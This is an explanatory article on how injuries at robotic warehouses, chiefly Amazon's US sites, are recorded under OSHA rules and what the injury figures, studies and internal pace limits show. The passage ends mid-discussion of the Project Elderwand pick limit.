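# What Warehouse Automation Records Reveal About Side Effects of Robot Fleets

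## How does a robotic warehouse work, and what is recorded when someone is hurt?

In a robotic warehouse, mobile robots do most of the carrying and people do most of the handling. Goods arrive by the truckload, go into storage, come out a few at a time when customers order them, and leave in boxes. In the goods-to-person layout, robots bring shelves or bins to a worker at a fixed station, so pickers no longer walk the aisles. Amazon did much to spread this design after 2012, when it bought Kiva Systems, an early maker of shelf-carrying robots. Each warehouse has a robot fleet, a group of many robots whose tasks and routes are assigned by shared software.

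People get hurt in robotic warehouses, as they do in any warehouse, and injury logs, inspection files and fire reports record the harm. These records are relevant to the study of side effects, which AI safety researchers have mostly studied in simulated worlds. A side effect is an unwanted change that a system causes while pursuing its objective, because the objective doesn't include avoiding it. Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot the sole goal of carrying a parcel across a hall as fast as possible, and a potted plant stands on the shortest path. The robot works properly and meets its goal, but it knocks the plant over because the engineer gave the plant no value. In a warehouse run for orders shipped per hour, a worker's shoulder injury may be a similar side effect, but its cause is harder to identify because managers, work targets and the building's design also affect how the software's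 decisions reach the worker.

Most of the public evidence concerns Amazon's warehouses in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, publishes injury figures for each site, and Amazon dominates them. Amazon employed 39% of all US warehouse workers in 2024, according to *Failure to Deliver*, a May 2025 analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center. The center is a coalition of labor unions that campaigns against Amazon's safety record. Findings about Amazon's American sites may not hold for a grocer in Britain or a parcel firm in China.

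### One order, from shelf to truck

Before anyone can order a phone charger, for example, a worker called a stower lifts it out of a bin at a workstation, turns, and puts it into a slot in a tall movable shelf unit, or pod. The pod then goes back to the storage floor.

When an order for a charger comes in, the software finds the pods that hold one and assigns a pod, a robot and a station. The robot, a low machine that fits underneath the pod, lifts it, carries it to the station and waits its turn. Hundreds of robots may be moving at once, and planning routes for all of them is a hard computing problem. At the station, a screen shows the picker which item to take and from which slot. The picker puts the charger in a bin, the robot drives the pod away, and the next pod arrives. Elsewhere in the building, a third group of workers, the packers, put items into boxes or envelopes, though machines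 do some of the packing. A truck takes the parcel to a sortation center, and another takes it to the delivery station, where drivers collect it.

*Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a tour of Amazon's fulfillment center in Kent, near Seattle. The site can handle more than a million items a day, using shelf-carrying robots called Hercules, pods, workstations and automatic packing machines.

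So people still stow, pick and pack. Technicians also repair the robots, and trained staff go onto the robot floor to free stalled machines or pick up items that have fallen from pods. Barriers keep everyone else off that floor, and pickers interact with the robots only through the opening at their station. Newer machines are less separated from people. Amazon's Proteus robot moves heavy carts in areas where employees are working, and its Robin and Cardinal arms sort and lift packages.

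*Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, sees two differences between these robots and earlier automation. For a century, he says, most automation took dangerous tasks away from workers and did them elsewhere. These robots work close to people, and "the robot has the ability to dictate the pace of work." A robot can set the pace even from behind a barrier. Pickers who walked between shelves had a short change of movement between items, which they lose when the next pod is already waiting.

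According to Wilkins, Amazon had more than a million robots in October 2026, alongside more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time workers. It had reached a million robots in 2025. The robot total covers the whole company and includes mechanical arms and pallet sorters as well as mobile robots. The British online grocer Ocado had roughly a thousand robots in a single warehouse, at Andover, before a fire destroyed the site in 2019. Its robots run on rails on top of a storage grid and pull bins up from below.

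Many Amazon buildings have no robots. Staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders, toured two Amazon sites during an 18-month investigation of the company. The majority staff's report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), describes the first as a fulfillment center of over 1.1 million square feet, with a first-aid clinic and an entire floor for robots. The second was a delivery station less than a fifth that size, with no robots or clinic. Delivery stations may get robots later. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations*, describes an internal Amazon plan, Project Tetromino, to automate them completely.

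### From an injury to a line in the log

Suppose the picker's shoulder starts to hurt. Whether this ever reaches a public record depends on what happens next.

US rules require most employers to log a work injury or illness as a "recordable injury" if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. First aid means only the 14 kinds of treatment listed in the rules, which include hot and cold packs and over-the-counter medicine at its normal strength. An employer doesn't have to log a shoulder injury if the worker needs only ice and an ordinary painkiller and returns to the same job, but must log it if a doctor prescribes something stronger or takes the worker off picking for a week.

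The employer then fills in two forms within seven days. On OSHA Form 301, an incident report for each case, the employer describes what the worker was doing just beforehand, what happened, what the injury was, and which object or substance directly harmed the worker. Form 300 is the site's running log, with one line per case giving the job title, date, place, a short description, and a mark for the most serious outcome. At the end of the year, the employer adds up the log on Form 300A, which also lists the average number of employees and the total hours they worked.

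Warehouses with 20 or more employees must send the annual summary to OSHA through its online Injury Tracking Application, and OSHA publishes the summaries. For years the public could see only these. OSHA has since released case-level data from Forms 300 and 301, beginning with injuries in 2023, so outsiders can count injuries week by week.

Employers must report the worst cases to OSHA separately and sooner: a work-related death within eight hours, and an in-patient hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24. OSHA publishes the non-fatal cases as severe injury reports, each with a short account of the event. These reports cover only the states where federal OSHA enforces the rules, so they leave out California and Washington, which have large Amazon sites but run their own programs.

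None of the forms has a field for robots. The closest is a free-text question on Form 301 about the object that did the harm. If a robot crushes a technician's foot, a search for "robot" will find the case only if the person who completed the form used that word instead of "drive unit" or "pod". A strained shoulder at a picking station is harder to trace, because the person would naturally write "box" or just describe reaching, and the entry would not show that a robot brought the shelf.

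### Turning cases into a rate

Raw counts mean little when one employer is far larger than another, so regulators use a rate. The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 stands for 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Dividing by hours matters at a company with many part-time and seasonal staff. In 2024 Amazon's US warehouse and logistics sites reported 39,062 cases. They had 819,757 employees on average, but by the Strategic Organizing Center's calculation those people worked the hours of 649,293 full-time ones, or about 1.3 billion hours. So:

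39,062 × 200,000 ÷ 1,298,586,000 = 6.0 per 100

Dividing by headcount instead would give 4.8, making the company look a fifth safer than it was. The Center also added up cases and hours across all sites before dividing, because averaging the site rates would give a small depot as much weight as a building with 5,000 workers.

Each case falls into one of three classes, leaving deaths aside. A lost-time case keeps the worker away for at least a day. In a light-duty case the worker stays on with restricted or different tasks. The remainder are "other" recordable cases, for example a wound that needed stitches but no change of job. The Center's figures for Amazon show how much the mix has moved (rates are per 100 full-time workers):

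| Class | Cases, 2020 | Rate, 2020 | Cases, 2024 | Rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 11,084 | 2.6 | 7,624 | 1.2 |
| Light-duty | 13,905 | 3.3 | 29,070 | 4.5 |
| Other | 2,708 | 0.6 | 2,368 | 0.4 |
| All recordable | 27,697 | 6.6 | 39,062 | 6.0 |

The lost-time rate more than halved in four years, while the light-duty rate rose by about a third. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have found restricted work for more of the people it would once have sent home. The forms don't show which explanation is right, because an injury's classification depends partly on what work the employer has to offer. According to the Senate HELP Committee, light duty at Amazon can mean dusting, cleaning the cafeteria or picking up garbage in the parking lot. Company policy limits light duty to 5% of a site's workforce and to 180 days, and workers go on unpaid leave if no such task is available.

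"Light" describes the task, so the injury can still be serious. Amazon's light-duty cases in 2024 led to more than 1.5 million days of restricted or changed work, or over seven weeks per case. Lost-time figures exclude these cases, which is a reason to be wary of those figures when they are quoted alone. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon cited a 75% fall in its US lost-time rate between 2019 and 2023. The Nation (2024) had already objected that the company's safety report highlighted that measure and did not address the light-duty rate.

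The only newer figures come from Amazon itself. It reports that in 2025 its US recordable rate fell 16% at sites it classes as warehousing and 19% at those it classes as courier services, while the lost-time rate in warehousing stayed flat.

### Which industry a building belongs to

Those two classes are codes from the standard North American industry classification, and every site reports under one of its codes. General warehousing and storage is 493110, and couriers and express delivery is 492110. The choice between them changes what a site's injury rate seems to mean. In its data for 2021, Amazon moved 393 sites from the first code to the second. The Strategic Organizing Center found no discernible change in the work people did there.

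Courier firms generally have higher injury rates than warehouses, as the National Employment Law Project, a worker advocacy group, pointed out in its criticism of Amazon, *Fact-Checking Amazon's Bogus Workplace Health and Safety Claims*. In 2023, Amazon's courier-coded sites had a recordable rate of 6.3, compared with industry averages of 9.7 for couriers and 4.8 for warehousing. Amazon could therefore describe its rate as significantly lower than the courier average. If the same sites had kept their old warehouse code and had the same injuries, their rate would have been about 30% above the industry average instead of 35% below it.

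Amazon defends the move by saying that its codes reflect the kind of work each part of the network does. A delivery station, which sorts parcels and loads vans, does look much like a courier's depot. A representative told The Nation that the categories are "subjective" and that competitors report under different codes. That may well be true, and it weakens every comparison with an industry average, including those unfavorable to Amazon.

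Several hundred Amazon sites disappear from code 493110 in the OSHA data in 2021, which breaks the series for anyone using that code to track injuries over time. In 2024 the code covered 456 of the 1,172 sites that Amazon reported. To work around this, the Strategic Organizing Center counts both codes in its company-wide totals and uses only the warehousing code when it compares Amazon with other employers. Neither code separates buildings with robots from buildings without them, so anyone comparing injuries in the two has to find a list of robotic sites elsewhere and match it to the OSHA data by hand.

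### What never reaches the forms

Some gaps in OSHA's records exist because its forms are meant to record injuries to people. They leave out near misses, stoppages, collisions that damage only robots, and fires that everyone escapes unhurt. Amazon collects some of this information through Dragonfly, an internal tool that employees use to report hazards, near misses and incidents. The company says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from Dragonfly in 2023. OSHA's public data do not include these reports.

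The forms also have no place to record the picker's pick rate (items taken per hour), the target for that shift, or how long the worker had been at the station. A claim that working fast causes strain therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as company studies, inspectors' measurements or surveys.

Strain injuries, or musculoskeletal disorders, are also hard to record on these forms. They involve damage to muscles, tendons, joints, nerves or discs from force, posture or repetition. The damage often builds up over months, but the forms require a date and an event. Form 300 has separate columns for skin disorders, breathing conditions, poisoning and hearing loss but none for musculoskeletal disorders, so the annual summary has no total for them. Amazon says they make up more than half of its recordable injuries, but outsiders can check that only by sorting through the case descriptions.

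### Does on-site first aid keep injuries off the log?

A more serious problem is that some injuries that belong in the log may be missing from it. Many Amazon sites have a first-aid clinic, which the company long called AMCARE and now calls a wellness center. Treatment beyond first aid makes a case recordable, so when a clinic keeps treating a worker with ice packs instead of sending them to a doctor they need, the case stays out of the statistics. The Senate HELP Committee concluded that this "may allow" Amazon to under-record injuries.

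Its strongest evidence comes from OSHA inspectors who reviewed injury logs at individual warehouses. At one in New York state, they found 11 unrecorded injuries from a month and a half that had needed care beyond first aid. At one in Texas, the logged rate looked too low compared with similar workplaces. The site had listed 7% of its 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable. That figure alone proves little, since most of the injuries could have been minor. But more than half of the injured workers had gone to the clinic at least twice, and OSHA's 2024 guidance treats repeated care for the same injury as medical care rather than first aid, even if each visit involves only ice or painkillers. (The regulation defines first aid by the type of treatment, so an employer could contest how far the guidance changes what it must log.) Across the company, the Committee counted recordkeeping violations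 at 20 or more sites since 2022. Inspectors can cite only violations from the previous six months, which makes a long-running pattern hard to establish.

Staff accounts are consistent with this. One warehouse safety manager told the Committee that the company preferred to handle injuries on site because "the minute someone gets sent out, it becomes recordable." Another safety worker described instructions to do everything possible to keep people from going to a doctor. The practice may be old. In Type Investigations' *Off the Books* (2019), a medical worker from an Amazon clinic recalled that safety staff wrote "non-recordable justifications" to argue for leaving incidents off the log, and that two regional managers had to approve each one.

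The Committee also obtained a training slide from August 2022 that appears to advise clinic staff to place an injured worker on light duty for the day of the injury only. Restrictions that end that day do not make a case recordable. The advice is therefore within the rules if the worker can return to normal tasks the next day, but the slide does not show whether injured workers could.

The Committee's comparison of two internal Amazon rates for 2019 and 2020, one for recordable injuries and one for all injuries, is less persuasive. The second rate is far higher, as it would be in any honest system that documents every small cut, which the Committee acknowledges is Amazon's policy. Amazon calls the comparison a red herring, and on this point its argument is stronger than the Committee's.

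The company also rejects the other claims. Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* quotes its spokesperson Kelly Nantel as saying, "There's zero truth to the claim that we systemically under-report injuries." The company says that the clinics give only first aid, that employees may see an outside doctor at any time, and that an OSHA investigation of its recordkeeping found only small clerical errors. It also notes that the Committee interviewed 135 people from a US workforce of more than 800,000.

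The sample is small, and the workers in it volunteered. But "clerical" does not seem the right word for 11 injuries missing from one building's records over six weeks. Amazon also complains that the allegations about its clinics rest on anonymous anecdotes and a citation at a single warehouse, but the report quotes OSHA documents from New York, Texas, New Jersey and Florida. Amazon's logged injury rate is best read as a minimum, though nobody has estimated the shortfall for the whole company or made a comparable check on its competitors, who may under-record too.

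If every site under-recorded injuries by the same share, comparisons between sites would still be valid, but the share may differ. Of the two buildings that the Committee's staff toured, the one with robots had a clinic and the one without robots did not. Two buildings are too few to establish a pattern. But if large robotic centers are generally the ones with clinics, and clinics do keep cases off the log, the public data will make robotic sites look safer relative to other sites than they really are.

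## Are injuries higher or lower where robots are installed?

Amazon's US fulfillment centers with robots have had fewer injuries that keep workers at home, and more injuries that don't, than those without robots. Whether that means more harm or less depends on which injuries one counts. Three academics found 40% fewer "severe" injuries in buildings with robots, while a newsroom and a union coalition each found that the rate of "serious" injuries was over 50% higher. Both results can be true because the two terms cover different parts of the injury log. But the definitions explain only part of the gap, and Amazon's own figures for 2022 don't fully match either result.

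### Fewer absences, more of everything else

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) tested whether robots reduce injuries by taking over the riskiest tasks, and whether they increase injuries among people doing the remaining tasks by making that work faster and less varied. It found evidence of both effects.

One study compared injuries at robotic and traditional Amazon fulfillment centers, using yearly records from 141 centers between 2016 and 2020. Robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that caused workers to miss days of work. They had 77% more non-severe injuries, which were recorded but involved no missed days.

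These percentages don't cancel out in any simple way, because they apply to different numbers of injuries. If a share *s* of the injuries at a traditional center are severe, the total at a robotic center changes by a factor of:

0.60 × *s* + 1.77 × (1 − *s*)

The factor equals 1, meaning no change, when *s* is about 0.66. So robotic centers would have fewer injuries overall only if lost-time cases made up more than about two-thirds of logged cases at traditional centers.

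Amazon's lost-time share was lower than that, though how much lower depends on the year. In 2020, lost-time cases were 40% of all recordable cases at its US sites, which implies about 30% more total injuries at robotic centers. A rough 2019 share can be calculated from the 2024 rates for Amazon's warehouses and the five-year percentage changes that Amazon published. It comes to about 4.8 lost-time cases out of 8.5 recordable injuries per 100 workers, or 56%, which implies only about 11% more total injuries. Both shares are averages over buildings with and without robots. If traditional centers had a larger lost-time share than robotic ones, as the study's results imply, the increase in total injuries was smaller than these estimates.

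The authors used Amazon's sales peaks to test whether a faster pace was responsible. Orders surge around Prime Day and Black Friday, and injuries may rise in any kind of building. The test therefore combines three comparisons: peak periods with ordinary ones, robotic centers with traditional ones, and sprains and strains with other injuries such as cuts, bruises and fractures. For example, if weekly strains rose during a peak by eight at a robotic center and by four at a traditional one, while other injuries rose by one at each, subtracting the rise in other injuries would leave seven extra strains at the robotic center and three at the traditional one, a difference of four.

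With the real data, the authors found a relative increase in sprains and strains at robotic centers during peaks. Neither a permanent difference between the buildings nor a peak that raised every kind of injury equally could produce this result. But something else that changes at peaks might explain it, such as robotic centers taking on more temporary staff.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* also analyzes thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic centers called the work "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC" (an older fulfillment center). They also described much higher targets, in some cases a pick rate two to three times that of a traditional center, and work so repetitive that some burned out or "zoned out". People who post about their jobs are not a random sample of the workforce, but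 the posts contain praise as well as complaints, and they describe both effects the researchers expected: less physical exertion and a faster, more monotonous job.

The 40% and 77% figures are associations, and Amazon chose which buildings got robots. Shelf-carrying robots suit goods small enough to fit in a pod, so televisions and furniture go through other buildings, where people lift heavier things. Some of the difference in severe injuries could therefore come from the goods handled rather than the robots. Robotic centers may also be newer, larger or staffed by less experienced people, and the reliability of any estimate of the robots' effect depends on how well it adjusts for such differences.

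Even a perfect adjustment couldn't separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the targets that came with them. The study can show what happened when Amazon installed robots and expected people to work faster, but not how many injuries a robotic center would have had with the old targets.

### Leaked records and union figures

The claim that robots make Amazon's warehouses more dangerous became widely known in September 2020. Reveal, the newsroom of the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, had obtained Amazon's internal safety reports and weekly injury numbers. The records covered more than 150 warehouses from 2016 through 2019, according to GeekWire. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reported that the rate of serious injuries over those years was more than 50% higher at the warehouses with robots.

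Robotic sites already had higher injury rates by the end of 2016, as Carrier Management (2020) noted, so the gap did not come from a single bad year. The company's overall rate then rose, and it missed its own targets for reducing injuries. Some buildings were far above the average. BFI3, a fulfillment center south of Seattle, had 22 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, according to Engadget.

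An earlier Reveal investigation, in 2019, found that the injury rate at Amazon's center in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived (Fortune, 2019). Comparing a building with itself over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different buildings, since the location stays the same. But journalists have reason to choose striking cases. Injuries were also rising across the company in those years, so some of Tracy's increase might have happened without robots.

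The Strategic Organizing Center found a similar gap, calculating that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the non-robotic sites, according to OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers*. That puts the non-robotic rate at about 5.1. The Center has an interest in the answer, since its affiliates include the Service Employees International Union and the Communications Workers of America, and *Failure to Deliver* ends by urging Amazon workers to organize unions. But its figures use injury data that Amazon itself reported, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

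All three comparisons depend on which injuries Amazon's sites chose to log, and they cover overlapping years. Agreement between Reveal and the Center is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sets of measurements would be. If clinics at robotic sites under-recorded injuries more than clinics at other sites did, that would affect all three comparisons.

Amazon objected to Reveal's use of the word "serious". The company said that the recuperation time it grants had inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon argued that an employer looks worse on this measure if it gives injured people time to recover instead of sending them straight back to their usual work. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to any measure that sorts injuries by what the employer did next, including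 the lost-time rate that Amazon prefers.

### "Severe" and "serious" are different counts

The Center counts an injury as serious if the worker can't return to her usual work afterwards, whether she stays at home or goes onto light duty. Its health and safety director, Eric Frumin, gave this definition to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Eric Frumin* (2022). Reveal also counted both job restrictions and days off. Burtch and colleagues count light duty as non-severe, and Amazon uses the phrase "the most serious injuries" only for lost-time cases.

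| Label | Used by | Lost-time | Light-duty | Other recordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Burtch and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Non-severe | Burtch and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serious | Reveal, Strategic Organizing Center | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Most serious" | Amazon | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a picker strains her shoulder and is reassigned to cleaning the cafeteria for two months. Burtch and colleagues would count the injury as non-severe, while the Center would count it as serious. If she instead stayed home for a week because her manager had no cleaning work for her, Burtch and colleagues would count the injury as severe, and the Center would still count it as serious.

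The log sorts cases by outcome, so none of these labels is a medical judgment. George Mason University gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries, and sprains and repetitive motion problems as examples of non-severe ones. Those examples are a fair guide to typical cases, but a sprained back counts as severe if the worker misses a shift, and a broken finger counts as non-severe if the worker can do another task, such as scanning labels, while it heals.

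The definitions explain why one source reports a fall and the others a rise. In 2020, lost-time cases were 44% of Amazon's serious injuries and light-duty cases were 56%. If robots cut lost-time cases by 40% and raised light-duty cases by 77%, then serious injuries would go up by about 25%:

0.60 × 0.44 + 1.77 × 0.56 = 1.25

The same buildings could therefore have far fewer severe injuries and a 25% increase in serious ones. That is only half the gap that Reveal and the Center reported, and the estimated 2019 mix gives an increase of less than 10%. For the increase to reach 50%, lost-time cases would have to make up less than a quarter of serious injuries at traditional centers, but Amazon's average share was well above that in both years.

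The rest of the difference may come from the buildings. Reveal and the Center compared plain averages, so their gap includes every difference between robotic and traditional warehouses, such as location, managers and a few sites as bad as BFI3. The plain average is the useful number for someone deciding where to work, because she will face the building's risk whatever its cause. But it is a poor measure of what the robots contributed, and the academic study is better evidence of that.

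### Could light duty alone explain the pattern?

An employer can lower its lost-time rate without preventing any injuries. For example, a traditional center might have 100 injuries in a year, of which 66 are lost-time cases and 34 are not. If it installs robots that have no effect on safety, but managers start finding restricted work for 26 injured people they would previously have sent home, the log will have 40 lost-time cases and 60 others. Lost-time cases will have fallen by 39% and other cases risen by 76%, almost exactly the changes Burtch and colleagues found.

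This could explain the study's result only if robotic centers offered light duty much more readily than traditional ones and traditional centers had a lost-time share of about two-thirds. That share is above the estimated 2019 average of 56%, but it is possible, since the average includes robotic centers with a lower share.

Two findings count against light duty as the whole explanation. Moving a case from lost-time to light duty doesn't change the number of serious injuries, but Reveal and the Center found more serious injuries at robotic sites. Light duty also doesn't explain the extra strains at sales peaks, because giving someone a different job doesn't change the type of injury. Changes in how cases are handled could still account for a good part of the 40% fall in severe injuries, which would make the fall weaker evidence that robots protect people from the worst accidents.

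Amazon's company-wide figures offer a partial check, since they cover a period in which the mix of cases changed greatly. These rates per 100 full-time workers come from the Strategic Organizing Center, and its counts of cases and days give the last two rows:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light-duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
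| Both together ("serious") | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Days away per lost-time case | 46 | 50 | 42 | 31 | 28 |

Between 2020 and 2024, Amazon's lost-time rate fell by more than half, but its rate of serious injuries fell by only 5%. If Amazon would earlier have logged every additional light-duty case as lost-time, relabeling would account for about 80% of the fall in lost-time cases. Burtch and colleagues found the same combination when comparing buildings, but these figures cover the whole company, including many buildings with no robots.

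The trend depends on the starting year, however. Amazon suspended discipline for slow work during part of 2020 because of the pandemic, as Frumin told the subcommittee, and its injury rate dropped. Nearly all of the rise in light-duty cases came in the following year. The light-duty rate was 4.5 in both 2021 and 2024, while the lost-time rate halved, so the combined rate of serious injuries fell by almost a fifth. Relabeling lost-time cases as light-duty cases can't lower the combined rate. If Amazon did move many people from sick leave to light duty in those years, other light-duty cases must have become rarer.

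The average absence fell from 46 days to 28. If Amazon had only moved the mildest lost-time cases to light duty, the average would have risen, because the longer absences would have remained. Either the injuries became milder or Amazon brought people back to restricted work sooner, which would also be a change in case handling.

The pattern was different in 2025, at least at the sites Amazon classes as warehouses, where the recordable rate fell by 16% but the lost-time rate didn't fall. Applying these changes to the Center's 2024 figures gives about 5.2 recordable injuries per 100 workers, with a drop of nearly a fifth in light-duty and other cases combined. A continuing shift from sick leave to light duty would have reduced lost-time cases and increased light-duty ones, so this looks more like a real improvement, unless more cases were going unlogged. Amazon reports that the lost-time rate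 at its courier-coded sites fell by 28%, more than the recordable rate did.

Amazon announced in 2021 that it would halve its injury rate by 2025. Measured from 2020, that meant a target of 3.3 recordable injuries per 100 workers. Reductions of 16% and 19% in its two main classes would lower the company-wide rate from 6.0 in 2024 to about 5, the lowest in the series but still about 50% above the target.

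### Amazon's comparison of its own buildings

Amazon says its robots have made work safer. In an article marking ten years of mobile robots, it recalled its early confidence that they would improve safety and added, "And, we were right." It cited shorter walking distances and less repetitive bending and twisting.

Amazon has also published figures showing that in 2022 its robotic sites had a recordable injury rate 15% lower than its non-robotic sites and a lost-time injury rate 18% lower, according to GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon's warehouses more efficient*. The lost-time difference is in the same direction as in Burtch and colleagues' study, but less than half as large. The recordable difference is harder to reconcile with the study, whose percentages imply a total recordable rate that was higher at robotic centers between 2016 and 2020, or at best about the same.

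Light duty can't explain this disagreement, because the recordable rate includes every logged case and doesn't change when cases move from one class to another. Robotic sites may have become safer between 2020 and 2022, through better workstations or more realistic targets. The buildings may also differ. Amazon compared plain averages, as Reveal did, so if the non-robotic group includes buildings that handle furniture and other heavy goods, its rate will be high for reasons unrelated to robots. Finally, clinics at robotic sites may have kept more injuries off the log.

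Amazon gave the percentages without saying how many sites they covered. Anyone could test the claim against OSHA's data if they had a list of the sites Amazon counted as robotic. The 15% is best treated as an unverified claim by a company that builds these robots and wants to install more of them, though the true figure may not be far off.

The Strategic Organizing Center replied that Amazon had one-third of the industry's workers and half of its serious injuries, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023). These figures compare Amazon with other employers, so they don't show whether Amazon's robotic buildings are safer than its other ones.

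### Amazon beside other warehouses

Amazon's warehouses differ from other companies' in much the same way that its robotic centers differ from its traditional ones. The Center's figures for 2024 cover sites that report under the general warehousing code, again per 100 full-time workers:

| Class | Amazon | Other employers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 1.0 | about 1.5 |
| Light-duty | 4.9 | about 1.5 |
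| Other recordable | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All recordable | 6.2 | 3.7 |

Amazon's rate of lost-time cases was about a third lower than its competitors', but its rate of serious injuries was nearly twice as high, at 5.9 against 3.0. Its "other" cases were less than half as common as elsewhere. This lends some support to Amazon's complaint about the word "serious", because it suggests that the company restricts people's work after injuries that another employer would log without changing the person's job. Counting every recordable case removes that distortion, and Amazon's rate was still 66% higher.

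The gap dates back to at least 2021 and has narrowed only slowly. Frumin put the serious injury rate that year at 6.8 at Amazon's warehouses and 3.3 elsewhere. The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* put Amazon's rate at 6.6 in 2022. The Center's case counts for 2021 also show that Amazon dealt with injured workers differently from other companies, with lost-time cases making up 23% of recordable cases at Amazon and 46% at other warehouses. That year, Amazon's 308 warehouses recorded 24,945 serious injuries, slightly more than the 24,338 at the other 4,184 sites combined.

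Amazon's preferred benchmark makes the difference look much smaller. In its March 2025 safety report, the company compared itself with the official average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 recordable injuries per 100 workers, rather than the average for all warehouses, which was 4.8. Amazon accounted for 79% of employment in warehouses of that size in 2024, so the higher average mostly reflects its own injuries, though large warehouses may well be the fairer comparison. The average for all warehouses also includes Amazon, which narrows the gap. The National Employment Law Project found that Amazon's light-duty rate of 5.1 was almost double the light-duty average for all warehouses and more than three times the rate of 1.6 for everyone else, as The Nation reported.

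This gap cannot be attributed to robots, because many of Amazon's buildings have none and some of its competitors use them. Amazon's warehouses are also far larger, averaging about 1,200 employees in 2021 compared with 167 at other companies, which makes it easier to find light-duty work for an injured person. A low lost-time rate and a high light-duty rate can therefore occur together for reasons other than automation, so finding both at a robotic center does not show that the robots caused them. This comparison is not yet available for 2025, because the latest study listed on the Strategic Organizing Center's *Health and Safety at Amazon* page ends with 2024.

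These comparisons of robotic and non-robotic buildings all come from Amazon's network, so the mix of injuries may differ at companies with different targets or sick-leave rules. Greenwood and his colleagues plan to extend their work to other industries and longer periods.

Broader research on robots and workplace injuries suggests the answer will vary. In *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, Reljic, Guarascio and De Simone argue that robots can increase pressure on workers even where they improve physical safety. The article, published by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body for robot makers, argues that the outcome depends on how a company introduces the robots and who controls them. Amazon decides both how many shelves the robots bring to a picker and how many items the picker must take from them in an hour.

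## Why do strain injuries rise when machines take over the walking and lifting?

Walking between shelves tires a picker's legs but rests her back and shoulders. Robots remove most of the walking, so she repeats the same few movements at a fixed station, more often and with shorter pauses. Two teams inside Amazon linked faster work at robotic warehouses to more injuries and proposed ways to slow the work. A third team disputed the link, and Amazon did not adopt the proposals. Most of the evidence supports some link between pace and strain, but estimates of its size vary widely.

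### How the rest between items disappears

Each reach or twist puts a small load on muscles, tendons and discs, which recover once the load stops. If the next load comes too soon, slight damage can build up until the worker feels pain. Even a job with no heavy lifting can injure a shoulder this way.

Amazon's robots made workers more productive by ending the long walks, according to Vox's *How the Amazon Way is transforming the future of work*. In the online posts that George Mason University analyzed, some people described pick rates two to three times those at traditional centers.

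Suppose a worker at a traditional center picks 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and spends 10 of those seconds handling the item and 20 walking. At a robotic station she might pick 266 an hour, the average for such sites in 2021, or one every 13.5 seconds. If each item still needs 10 seconds of handling, the pause between items shrinks from 20 seconds to 3.5, and her arms and back work for 44 minutes of every hour instead of 20.

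Many workers face higher targets than that. Three pickers told the Senate HELP Committee that Amazon expected 350 items an hour from them, and a fourth said 450. Workers who seal small parcels by machine reported a target of 600 an hour, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. In a chart in its ergonomics policy, Amazon rates strain injuries as "very likely" when someone repeats a movement frequently and for much of a shift, and the Committee placed these jobs in that category.

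Robots can also improve a picker's posture. Amazon tells workers to stay in the "power zone", roughly between mid-thigh and mid-chest, which is difficult when the next item sits at the top or bottom of a tall pod. Amazon's newer Sequoia system presents goods within that zone (Fortune, 2024). Amazon says its algorithms at other fulfillment centers steer picking and stowing toward the zone, reducing cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. But a faster pace can cancel these gains. If each pick loads the back 5% less, about 125 more picks in an average shift would return the total load to its previous level.

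### A limit of 1,940 picks

Around 2021, Amazon ran a study called Project Elderwand to work out how many items a picker at a robotic warehouse could take in a shift without overloading the lower back. According to the Senate HELP Committee, which obtained an internal report on the study, the team set an upper limit of 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift. Pickers get two half-hour breaks, so the limit is about 216 picks an hour, or one every 16.7 seconds.

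The average picker was taking 2,398 items per shift, or one every 13.5 seconds, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. The limit ranged from 1,690 to 1,940 items, and the average picker needed about three more seconds per item to stay within even the higher figure. The team also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 items in a shift.

That estimate makes it possible to calculate what the limit would have achieved. The average picker was 458 picks over it, which gives:

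458 ÷ 100 × 0.7% = 3.2%

458 ÷ 100 × 0.9% = 4.1%

The excess picks therefore added about 3% to 4% to the risk of injury. But the Committee, citing the same Amazon document, says the limit would have cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, about five times as much.

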